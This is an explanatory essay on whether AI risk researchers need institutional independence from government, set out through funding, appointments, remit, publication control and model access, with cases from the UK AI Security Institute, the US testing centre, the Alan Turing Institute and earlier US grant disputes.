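# Whether AI risk researchers need independence from government

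## Who studies AI risk, and what independence from government means

AI risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Others analyse policy or work on alignment, the problem of making systems behave as their designers intend. Governments pay for much of this research and employ many of the people who do it, but they also buy AI systems, regulate them and count on the industry for economic growth. Research on risk can therefore cast doubt on a government's own plans. Science policy has long faced the question of whether researchers need institutional distance from ministries and political offices, and events at the American and British government institutes in 2025 and 2026 have made it a practical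 question for AI.

AI risk researchers work in government, universities, charities, think tanks and companies, and some sit on expert panels convened by states. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That makes it part of a ministry rather than an arm's-length body, the British term for a publicly funded organisation that ministers do not run day to day. Its staff and budget page lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart CAISSI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from 2025 until 2026, belongs to the Commerce Department and receives about $10 million this year, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. University researchers often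 depend on public grants, some of which come from AISI, and one of AISI's research directors also leads a laboratory at Oxford. Other researchers work at charities and think tanks, such as the testing organisation METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their own safety teams. The best-known expert panel is the group of academics under Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, whom the British government commissioned in 2023 to summarise the science of advanced AI.

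Government laboratories are the newest of these employers. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced models, with an initial £100 million. On 2 November, during the international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Ministers promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), added that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and that only governments could run tests requiring very sensitive national security knowledge. The United States announced its institute in the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. By October 2024 Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024),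 in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with such an institute. None of the first three had regulatory powers, but they attracted well-known scientists. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, went to the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment in industry, went to the British one. Since then political offices have gained much more control over the American institute, while the British one has grown inside its ministry.

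### Five channels of control

Researchers have institutional independence when rules, rather than goodwill, prevent a funder or superior from deciding what they study, who does the work or what they publish. Philip Pettit's political theory of non-domination, which Rost (2026) applies to AI governance in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives a reason to insist on rules. It requires that nobody hold an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the lives of others. By that test, a minister who could cancel an awkward study dominates the researchers even if the minister has never done so.

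There is a serious objection to including formal rules in the definition of independence. Comparing European regulators, *The independence of regulatory authorities* finds that formally independent regulators are not always independent in practice, so a good statute guarantees little. It also finds that some regulators are independent in practice without formal independence, which means that the lack of a statute does not prove interference. Rules still belong in the definition because independence that rests on custom is tested only when a conflict comes, and a new government can end the custom at once.

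A government can influence research through money, appointments, the remit (the official statement of what a body may and must work on), publication, and access to models or secret information. State auditors, who examine the accounts of the governments that pay them, drew up a similar list long ago. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence*, from their world organisation, INTOSAI, sets out eight principles for supreme audit institutions (SAIs). Six of them, as listed in PASAI's *8 Pillars of Independence*, concern the same five channels: heads who are secure in their posts, a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, the right to report, freedom over the content and timing of reports, and financial autonomy. The other two call for a legal framework and a way to follow up on recommendations.

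Protection from one kind of influence does not guarantee protection from another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as testing in which evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from developers or infrastructure suppliers. It also requires that evaluators have the capability to run and repeat tests and the continuity to go on doing so. The paper notes that an evaluator may publish freely but have precarious resources, or have ample resources but face restrictions on its findings. In one of its cases, researchers at Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a joint exercise in 2025, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.

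The same unevenness appears in each of the five channels.

Funding is the most familiar part of independence. Most state auditors in the Commonwealth have their own law, but according to PASAI's *Making SAI independence a reality*, some still need the approval of the government they audit to get their funding. AISI's position is almost the reverse. In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show a continued need for it. That is generous, since 88% of the 48 regulators in an OECD survey received their budgets one year at a time, which the OECD regards as a risk for undue influence. But the promise was made in a policy paper, which does not bind the next government.

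Government can influence a research body through appointments even where the scientific work looks free. AISI publishes its research and has reported major safety gaps in every leading model that it tested. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, are both former AI advisers to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new post in the names of the Prime Minister and the AI minister, along with a second one as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The people who answer for AISI's findings therefore also advise the government, though nothing here suggests pressure on any finding.

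A body with money and staff may still be unable to choose its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want AISI to help build a private industry that tests AI systems, and they think no other public body is better placed to do it. But they concede that this is outside the institute's current remit as a security research body, and that adding it would take a political decision.

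The department wrote in 2023 that the institute would "appropriately share" its findings with policymakers, companies, foreign partners and the public, but did not define what was appropriate or say who would judge. AISI's scientists may be free to choose their methods but have no settled right to make the final decision on publication. Some discretion is unavoidable, since a full account of how a model helped to plan an attack could be useful to an attacker. Auditors face secrecy problems too, but their declaration still leaves the content and timing of reports to them.

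AISI's comfortable budget helped it least with access to models. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the developer releases it, but it has no legal power to compel a company to hand a model over. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. It is less clear how much access AISI lost. Ministers never confirmed a general loss, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes, although AISI had disclosed that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The request came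 from the US government, which does not fund AISI, so a list of AISI's protections against its own ministers would not have covered this risk.

### What independence does not mean

A research institute can be fully accountable and still decide its own findings, although ministers sometimes hear a request for independence as a request to spend public money without answering for it. Under Mark Bovens's definition, which Rost uses, accountability means that others can observe what a body does, a competent forum can make it justify its conduct, and that forum can impose consequences. PASAI's *SAI independence checklist* advises state auditors to make themselves fully accountable for their resources in return for more independence. The third part of the definition is the difficult one, because a budget cut can be a way of holding an institute to account or a way of putting pressure on it, depending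 on who makes the cut and on what grounds. A parliamentary committee that cuts the budget over waste is holding the institute to account, whereas a minister who cuts it over an unwelcome result is steering the institute.

Researchers can be independent of government without being politically neutral, because neutrality describes a person and independence describes the arrangements they work under. A tenured academic with strong party views is independent but partisan, while a civil servant can be scrupulously impartial and still lack independence because a minister picks the topics. Bias among researchers is still a problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes financial from political and ideological conflicts of interest, and concludes that disclosure and recusal can manage the financial ones while the others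 are harder to identify and contain. If the government tried to reduce bias by screening researchers for their opinions, it would gain control over who is appointed.

Most current writing on independent AI testing is about the tester's independence from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that people who move between auditor and company observe cooling-off periods. For assessors who work inside a developer, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets a minimum of full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts and no significant commercial ties. A directorate that takes every instruction from a minister could meet most of these conditions. It would also be independent in the sense used in the British founding paper, which presented government testing as "independent of commercial pressures". Araujo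 and colleagues think that government status may have protected the institutes against capture by industry.

Distance from AI companies can conflict with distance from government. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the US centre in the spring of 2026 after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. If the report is right, the decision put the centre further from a company it tests, but it also showed how easily a political office could dismiss the director.

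### Why the state's position is unusual in AI

In most sciences the state is mainly a funder and perhaps also a regulator. In AI it may be funder, regulator, customer, military user and promoter of the industry at the same time. The EU's AI Office both regulates the market and evaluates models. In the paper that founded the British institute, the department described health service trials of AI for detecting breast cancer and looked forward to AI that would save teachers and police officers time. It expected better safety to "pave the way for increased adoption". The US Commerce Department houses CAISI, which tests Anthropic's models. According to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), in June 2026 the same department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. A government that pays for a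 test may therefore find a bad result awkward for its own hospital programme, defence contract or growth strategy.

A government that promotes AI arguably has reasons to want honest tests, since a disaster would set the industry back by years. The British department makes more or less this argument, which is fair for dangers that would soon become apparent but weaker for harms that may occur after the next election or abroad. Governments have also combined similar roles in nuclear energy.

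The government's control over the thing being studied has fewer parallels in other fields. A climatologist can measure the air without anyone's permission, but the most advanced AI models run on the computers of a few companies, and the leading companies are American. The September request to OpenAI and Anthropic was enough to put a foreign laboratory's work in doubt without any law or budget cut.

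### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong claim is that everyone who researches AI risk needs institutional independence from government, in all five channels and on every topic, because a state with so many interests in AI will eventually distort the research it controls. A single kind of work that insiders do at least as well as independent researchers would refute this claim. The British government's example is testing that requires secret knowledge of weapons or cyber operations. But independent researchers might be able to do this testing too, since state auditors claim both independence and unrestricted access to information, and a research body with its own statute could in principle hold security clearances. A better example might be advice that ministers act on only because they know and trust the adviser.

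The weak form of the claim is that only some kinds of work need independence, and perhaps only from certain channels of government control. Research that could embarrass or restrain the government funding it, such as a study of whether a ministry's own AI purchases are safe, would need it most, while writing shared software for running tests would hardly need it at all. This version is more plausible, but it is also easier to defend dishonestly, because anyone can escape a counterexample by redrawing the categories afterwards. Its defenders therefore have to specify in advance which work needs protection and who decides, since a ministry that decides for itself regains control through the remit. Work can also move between categories. A test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack is routine technical work, but it stops being routine if the government that ordered it wants to use the same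 model against an adversary.

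## How government money shapes which questions are studied

A ministry that would rather fund research on protecting power stations than research on its own use of AI can usually put more money into the first subject and let researchers respond, without forbidding anything. Some of its money will be directed funding, for topics the funder chooses, and some will be investigator-led funding, for questions that researchers propose and other researchers judge. Officials can steer both because a grant depends on many decisions, from the government's budget to the end of the project.

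### The life of a grant

A government first shapes which questions are studied through its budget lines, the sums it sets aside for particular purposes. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the British Budget of autumn 2026 gave more than £415 million to AI security, including a further £120 million for AISI, £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. All of this could pay for AI risk research. But none of the lines names the harms that may follow when the state itself uses AI, for example to assess benefit claims, so researchers on that subject have to look elsewhere for funding.

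A funding agency then divides its money into themes. The government allocated £38.6 billion to the largest British agency, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), in the 2025 Spending Review. According to techUK's *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy*, almost half of the budget will back curiosity-driven research, while UKRI will develop its priority programmes in partnership with the government. AI is its biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030, at £1.6 billion. Part of that sum pays for work UKRI does for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for both UKRI and AISI. The plans for that part may still change, according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

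Officials next write the call for applications, and their wording can settle part of the answer in advance. For example, a call for research on the safe adoption of AI in hospitals invites applicants to study how hospitals should adopt it, so someone who wants to study whether hospitals should adopt it at all has to reframe the question to fit the call.

From October 2026, UKRI is working with research organisations to hold down the number of applications for popular calls, and concentrating its money for government priorities on larger and longer awards, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*. Both measures save effort, but they probably favour big established groups over a lone researcher with an awkward question. UKRI staff will also test an initial sift in which they can reject applications themselves, and in some calls assessors will weigh scientific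 excellence against the call's strategic aims. A proposal that reviewers rate as the best science could then lose to a weaker one that fits the aims better. None of this openly breaks the Haldane principle, the British rule that researchers and not ministers choose individual projects, because no minister makes the choice.

A laboratory that wins government funding signs a contract, which may give the funder a say over publication. Most grants last only a few years, so a laboratory that hopes for renewal has a reason not to embarrass its funder. If the contract allows it, officials can also end a project early, and researchers on other projects will notice when they do.

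### How funding odds move researchers

Suppose a researcher can apply for a grant to study either the risks of the AI systems her government buys or the protection of power stations from AI-assisted hackers. She thinks the first topic matters more, so she values a finished study on it at 1.5 and one on power stations at 1. The government has put most of its money into protecting power stations, so her chance of a grant is 10% for the first topic and 30% for power stations. Multiplying value by chance gives an expected value of 0.15 for the first topic and 0.30 for power stations, so she applies to study power stations. She would have chosen the first topic if the chances were equal, but at these odds she would have to value it more than three times as much as power stations to choose it.

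Other researchers make the same calculation, and the odds of funding change as they switch topics. Suppose 100 researchers share her values, and a funder pays for 5 projects on A and 15 on B. If 50 apply for each topic, the odds are 10% and 30%, as in the example. Applicants will leave A until both topics offer the same expected value. That happens with about 33 applicants for A and 67 for B, when the odds are about 15% and 22.5% and the expected value is about 0.225. About two-thirds of the researchers then propose work on B, although all of them think A is more important.

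Funders have to offer scientists a lot of money to change subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, invited proposals on a named topic. It found that moving them even to marginally different work took a substantial amount of money. An abstract of the working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a small shift (one standard deviation) at a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract no longer gives those figures, so they are only a rough guide. The American Economic Association's summary adds that a call's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the money on offer. Funders do little to help scientists pay for the change. In *Scientist led or mission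 oriented* (2019), Myers wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory.

This evidence suggests that a ministry cannot easily use grants to move established scientists to a new subject. If the drawbacks of switching outweigh the 0.15 difference between the two expected values, the researcher in the example will stay with A. But she will then spend most years without a grant, while the specialists in B hire students and expand. Money can therefore change a field by affecting who remains in it, even if few researchers switch topics. AI risk research may be easier to steer than the biomedical laboratories that Myers studied, because the field is young and many of its researchers have little invested in one topic.

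### The chilling effect

Researchers also react when politicians only threaten to take money away. When researchers drop or reword work because they expect trouble, without being ordered to, it is called the chilling effect. The best-known study of it concerns a dispute over American sex research.

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on it, and withdrew none.

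For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers on the list, then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. About half (51%) said they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their applications. One wrote that they now studied "women at risk" instead of sex workers. Another 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7% had reframed their work, such as by studying married couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. Four researchers changed jobs or left the country. About a tenth felt proud to be on the list, but even researchers who said the attack had strengthened their commitment censored themselves.

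Most of the researchers thought the rewording was harmless, but some reported that NIH officials had recommended the new words, and that the advice occasionally amounted to proposing a different project. A quarter said the dispute had made them more likely to seek funding outside the NIH. Yet 74 of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again, and interviewees explained that only federal grants could pay for studies on the scale they wanted.

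Kempner acknowledges weaknesses in her evidence. She asked people to recall events from two or three years earlier, she had no comparison group of researchers who were not on the list, and half of those she approached did not reply. Three declined because they feared that a court or Congress might demand the data. She therefore does not claim to have proved that the dispute caused the self-censorship. Still, people who had kept their grants reported a striking amount of it.

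The American dispute over gun research went further, because Congress acted. In 1996 Representative Jay Dickey, with the support of the National Rifle Association, added a clause to the federal spending bill that barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its funds to "advocate or promote gun control". According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, Congress also cut the agency's budget by the exact amount it had been spending on gun injury research. The Dickey Amendment did not forbid research, but people read it as a ban. By 2011 Congress had extended similar language to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

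*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that the number of publications began to fall in the late 1990s or early 2000s and kept falling for about a decade, in the social, clinical and life sciences alike. The count does not show whether fear or the loss of money caused the fall, and gun deaths had also fallen in the 1990s, which may have reduced interest in the subject. The change in the kind of research is clearer. According to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the justice department, funded work on guns throughout. Criminal justice researchers mostly study deterrence and investigation, whereas public health researchers, whose questions lost their main funders, look for social causes that a government could address before anyone fires a shot.

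The amendment's effects took years to undo. President Obama issued a memorandum in January 2013 clarifying that the CDC could study gun violence, but the NIH funded only three studies explicitly on gun injuries in the period that followed. Large sums came after Congress agreed with his reading of the amendment. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* reports that the CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022, and describes the poorly organised data that researchers inherited after decades of little funding.

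### Control over findings

Government funders can also interfere after the research is done. In August 2006 Yazahmeidi and Holman surveyed public health academics at 17 Australian universities, and 302 (46%) replied. *An end to suppressing public health information* (Holman, 2008) reports that 64 of them (21%) described suppression of their own work. Agencies mostly did this by toning down results, or by delaying or prohibiting publication. In 48% of cases the researchers thought the agency had objected because their work drew attention to failings in health services. They judged that the agency had succeeded in 87% of instances. These figures rest on the researchers' accounts alone, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

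The contracts lend the accounts some support. In 2012 the Australian public health researcher Kypros Kypri won a grant of less than $50,000 for a pilot study of alcohol screening in a hospital. *Suppression clauses in university health research* (Kypri, 2015) recounts that the draft contract would have given the state agency ownership of the results, a veto over publication and the right to end the project at any time for its own convenience. When Kypri objected, the agency told him that he could give up the grant. His university's lawyers called the draft "a nice clear contract". After months of argument the agency conceded all three points, said it had left the termination clause in by mistake, and insisted that the concession set no precedent. This is one contract on an uncontroversial subject, and Kypri could refuse it because nobody's salary depended on the money.

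A wider survey suggests that the problem extends beyond Australia. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues contacted the people responsible for 208 published trials of programmes on smoking, diet, sexual health and similar subjects. Of the 104 who replied, 18% reported that a funder had tried to suppress or alter something about that trial. The true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 59%, depending on the experience of those who did not reply. The sample also excluded any trial whose funder had prevented its publication. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Sir Stephen Sedley, a former judge, who found that the British Department of Health had deliberately held back findings on minimum prices for alcohol, so that Parliament decided the matter without them.

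Suppression may depend on the kind of government funder. In the same survey, 28% of researchers with money from ministries and other bodies with wider duties reported suppression (nine people), against 19% of those with money from dedicated research agencies (five people). Chance could easily explain a difference based on so few people. But a real difference is plausible, because a ministry has policies to defend and a research council mostly does not, and Kypri notes that Australia's two main research councils impose no publication restrictions of the kind he met. AISI gives grants from inside a ministry, so it is closer to the first kind of funder.

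*How governments influence public health research* (Senior, Teimouri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on the subject and found only 17 relevant documents, most of them Australian or British. Thirteen described mainly negative influence, though researchers who have quarrelled with a funder are more likely to write about government influence than those who have not. Only four dealt with what the reviewers call subtle influence, which changes the course of research without anyone noticing. The low number is unsurprising, because survey respondents can only report influence they noticed.

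### The American grant terminations of 2025

In 2025 the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science, together terminated thousands of grants early, usually saying that the work no longer matched their priorities. In April the NSF announced that it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation if others could use the work to restrict protected speech. Studies of how people use AI to produce and spread false content can fit that description, so an AI researcher could lose a grant even if no official had taken a view on AI risk. In the same year officials rewrote the agreement for partners of the US AI institute.

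President Trump made political review of federal grants permanent on 7 August 2025 with an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. A senior political appointee in each agency now has to check new funding calls and awards against the President's priorities. Peer reviewers' recommendations had always been legally advisory, but agencies had usually followed them. Under the order, appointees must not routinely defer to them. The order also directs agencies to reserve the right to end grants for convenience, the same power that Kypri's funder claimed it had left in his contract by accident.

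The courts have given researchers only partial protection. In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the NIH grant terminations were unlawful and ordered the agency to restore the money. On 21 August the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the order to restore the money, because such claims probably belonged in a separate court that handles government contracts. It left in force the judge's ruling against the guidance behind the terminations. In September another Boston judge ruled that the government had broken the law when it cancelled Harvard's research grants. A university can therefore win a ruling that a policy was illegal and still have to bring a second case to recover the money, by which time its research staff may have left.

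Ginexi, a critic of these changes, argues in her opinion essay *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* that they amount to restructuring the eighty-year-old system in which scientists decide what science the NIH funds. A count of cancelled grants does not show how many other researchers have since avoided certain subjects. But the researchers Kempner surveyed censored themselves after a failed vote and a list sent in error, so thousands of actual cancellations probably had at least as much effect.

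### The Alan Turing Institute

The British government redirected the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, by pressuring it rather than cancelling its funding. The institute is a charity with its own trustees and the backing of more than a dozen universities, but it depends on public money.

The Alan Turing Institute's difficulties began before any minister intervened. In April 2024 an independent panel found clear value in its work but concluded that its governance was holding it back, as Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported. The panel also urged UKRI to provide sustained core funding, which supports the whole institution rather than single projects. The government had recently announced £100 million for work on health, the environment, and defence and national security, according to UKRI's *Review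 to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. At the end of that year 93 employees signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, announced that the institute would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects, as BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, asking it to concentrate on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that the country controls itself. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that work outside defence "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus". Kyle also called for executives with a relevant background to lead the change. He wrote that the institute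 should continue to receive the money it needed for its reforms, but that the government might review its longer-term funding as early as the following year. The institute had secured its five-year, £100 million funding deal only a year before, according to Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*.

Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding unless the institute did more defence research. The published extracts of his letter contain no explicit threat, but the letter both demanded change and mentioned a funding review, and trustees would naturally connect the two. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* reports that Kyle acknowledged the institute was independent but insisted on value for money. On 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to "step up" work on defence,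 national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025).

Computer Weekly links the letter to the removal of 78 projects from the institute's portfolio. But Girolami had announced cuts of about that size three months before Kyle wrote, so the letter cannot explain most of the closures, unless ministers had already been pressing the institute in private. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) blames the institute's own record and dismisses the complaints as coming from staff who had lost their projects. Kyle's influence is clearer in the institute's later decisions. In October 2025 it announced a mission to protect energy, transport and other infrastructure from cyberattacks, and commissioned a former air commodore to advise its board on defence (Think Digital Partners, *New Turing programme aims to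 harness AI for national priorities*, 2025). It kept a programme on environmental forecasting.

Ministers presented all this as reform. In September, Lord Vallance told the House of Lords on the government's behalf that the institute still had to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). On 30 October, another member asked how the government would stop the new cyber defence programme from taking money from other AI research. Baroness Lloyd began her answer on 12 November by describing Kyle's letter as a proposal (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

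This direction continued after Kyle left the department that autumn. A UKRI review in 2026 found scientific excellence at the institute but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. Kyle may have been right about the institute, or reviewers working for a government funder may have taken his priorities as given. The panel also recommended reinstating external scientific advice, so the institute had evidently lacked outside scientists who might have judged a minister's wishes on their merits.

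By late 2026 the institute was more settled. Its new head, George Williamson, told the Guardian that its priority was national resilience, as summarised in UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*. He still planned work on weather forecasting, agriculture and detecting disinformation, and argued that climate problems are part of national security. He may believe this, but it also resembles the way Kempner's researchers kept their subjects by renaming them. In October the institute advertised a senior post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. A midterm review published at the end of November found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

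Some of the new work is itself AI risk research, such as protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks. But an institute with defence at the core of its mission is badly placed to ask whether the armed forces are using AI safely, and that question could disappear from its programme without anyone forbidding it.

### Priorities and interference

A government may reply that public money should be spent on public priorities. Ministers answer to voters, unlike panels of professors, who have their own fashions and favourite subjects. A government that believes hostile states will use AI to attack hospitals could reasonably expect some say in whether anyone studies the problem. Kempner, though concerned about self-censorship, accepts that the public should have a voice in decisions about science. Directed research is not necessarily wasteful either. Myers found that its extra cost may be more than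 offset because the scientists who compete for directed grants are more productive.

The reply justifies choosing subjects openly and in advance, but not choosing results or punishing a particular project or researcher. Holman draws a similar line for contracts. He thinks a government may commission research purely for internal use if it says so at the outset and does not decide on publication after seeing the findings. He would also give an agency a fixed period of 30 to 60 days to comment on a draft, so that it can correct errors and prepare a response but not block the report.

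| Stage | Ordinary priority-setting | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and theme | More money for a broad subject, announced in advance | A cut aimed at one unwelcome line of research |
| Call | A topic open to any answer | Wording that rules out an unwelcome answer |
| Selection | A published weight for strategic aims | An official's veto on a single proposal that reviewers support |
| Contract | A fixed period for comments | A right to approve or delay publication |
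| Renewal and termination | Review against criteria known from the start | Cancellation because of a study's findings or its vocabulary |

By this standard the Dickey Amendment was interference, because the matching budget cut singled out one programme. The American order of 2025 allows political appointees both to set priorities, by checking the theme of a funding call, and to interfere, by rejecting a single award that reviewers have recommended. Kyle's letter is harder to classify. He named a broad theme in a letter that soon became public, as a minister is entitled to do, but he also asked for new executives and wanted existing work reoriented partway through a five-year settlement.

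If one body sets all the research themes, its choices can leave the same gaps as a veto, even when they are legitimate. American gun research survived in part because the Justice Department had its own research budget when the CDC withdrew. British AI research has less of this protection because DSIT is responsible for both AISI and UKRI, and UKRI provides much of the Turing Institute's money. Companies and foundations can fund some of the missing research, but on their own terms.

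## How political offices took control of the US AI testing centre

A government has to work through applications and contracts to influence researchers it funds with grants. It has more direct power over scientists it employs, because it can replace their director, change their remit and stop a report. American officials have used all three powers over the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI models.

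The Trump administration has renamed the US AI Safety Institute twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Under all three names it has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory best known for its work on measurement. Congress had not established it or defined its duties in law when it began. A bill to do so cleared the House science committee only in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

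### Disputes under Biden

Politicians and officials were arguing about the institute's direction before Trump returned to office. In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety, including a grant to RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the American military. They objected that NIST had not announced an open competition, and that much AI safety research cited only other work in the field and had not faced criticism from outside experts. That month Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risks. The committee was intervening in a funding decision, but its demand for open competition was ordinary oversight, since it would apply to any recipient.

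In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's plan to give Paul Christiano a senior post at the institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, and many of them think AI could cause human extinction. Raimondo made Christiano head of AI safety in April anyway.

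Critics of these decisions argued more broadly that politics had pushed a neutral measurement laboratory towards extreme and speculative risks. They had a point about appointments. Raimondo, a politician, apparently overrode some of NIST's own staff, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had worked on Biden's executive order on AI. But the institute's work was broader than the critics implied. It encouraged its outside partners to look for models that discriminated by race, gender, age or wealth, which is a present harm. In late 2024 it also published results about American products, in joint reports with its British counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

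The Trump administration did not remove everyone associated with extreme risks. Christiano, whom the previous administration appointed, was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### A new agreement and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day he took office in January 2025, and Kelly left the following month. In March the administration changed the institute's remit by revising the cooperative research agreement under which a NIST consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and charities worked with it. Wired reported that the new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from its partners. Instead, NIST asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped its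 requests for work on discriminatory models and for tools to trace the origin of content and label synthetic material.

The phrase "ideological bias" leaves more room for officials' own opinions than the wording it replaced. The subject is a reasonable one for research, since chatbots can lean politically and researchers can try to measure how much. But two laboratories could agree on how to test whether a model treats loan applicants differently by race more easily than on which answers are ideological. NIST could not use these agreements to pay its partners, so the government was changing the research agenda of people it did not fund. A partner that disliked the new wording could leave, but it would lose its place in the consortium's work on testing and standards.

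The U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute publicly in June 2025. Its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the change as making the institute a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes Lutnick's complaint that others had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre was now to review foreign AI systems, work with defence and intelligence agencies, and represent the United States in international discussions. A year later, officials who wanted to give security more weight told the centre to stop publishing.

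The new name changed the centre's public purpose more than its daily work. Two sources told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing advanced models and doing research, as it had since the Biden years. In the spring of 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. NIST also lists agreements with OpenMined, a non-profit, and with the agency that handles much federal purchasing, which wanted help evaluating AI systems before the government bought them. Up to then, political offices had changed the centre's purpose, but there is little sign that they controlled individual reports.

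### April to July 2026

In April 2026 the White House used its power over appointments at the centre. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and was out of the post four days later. His departure is public, but the explanations for it come from unnamed sources. The Washington Post attributed it to his past job at Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials traced the decision to the administration's feud with the company. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

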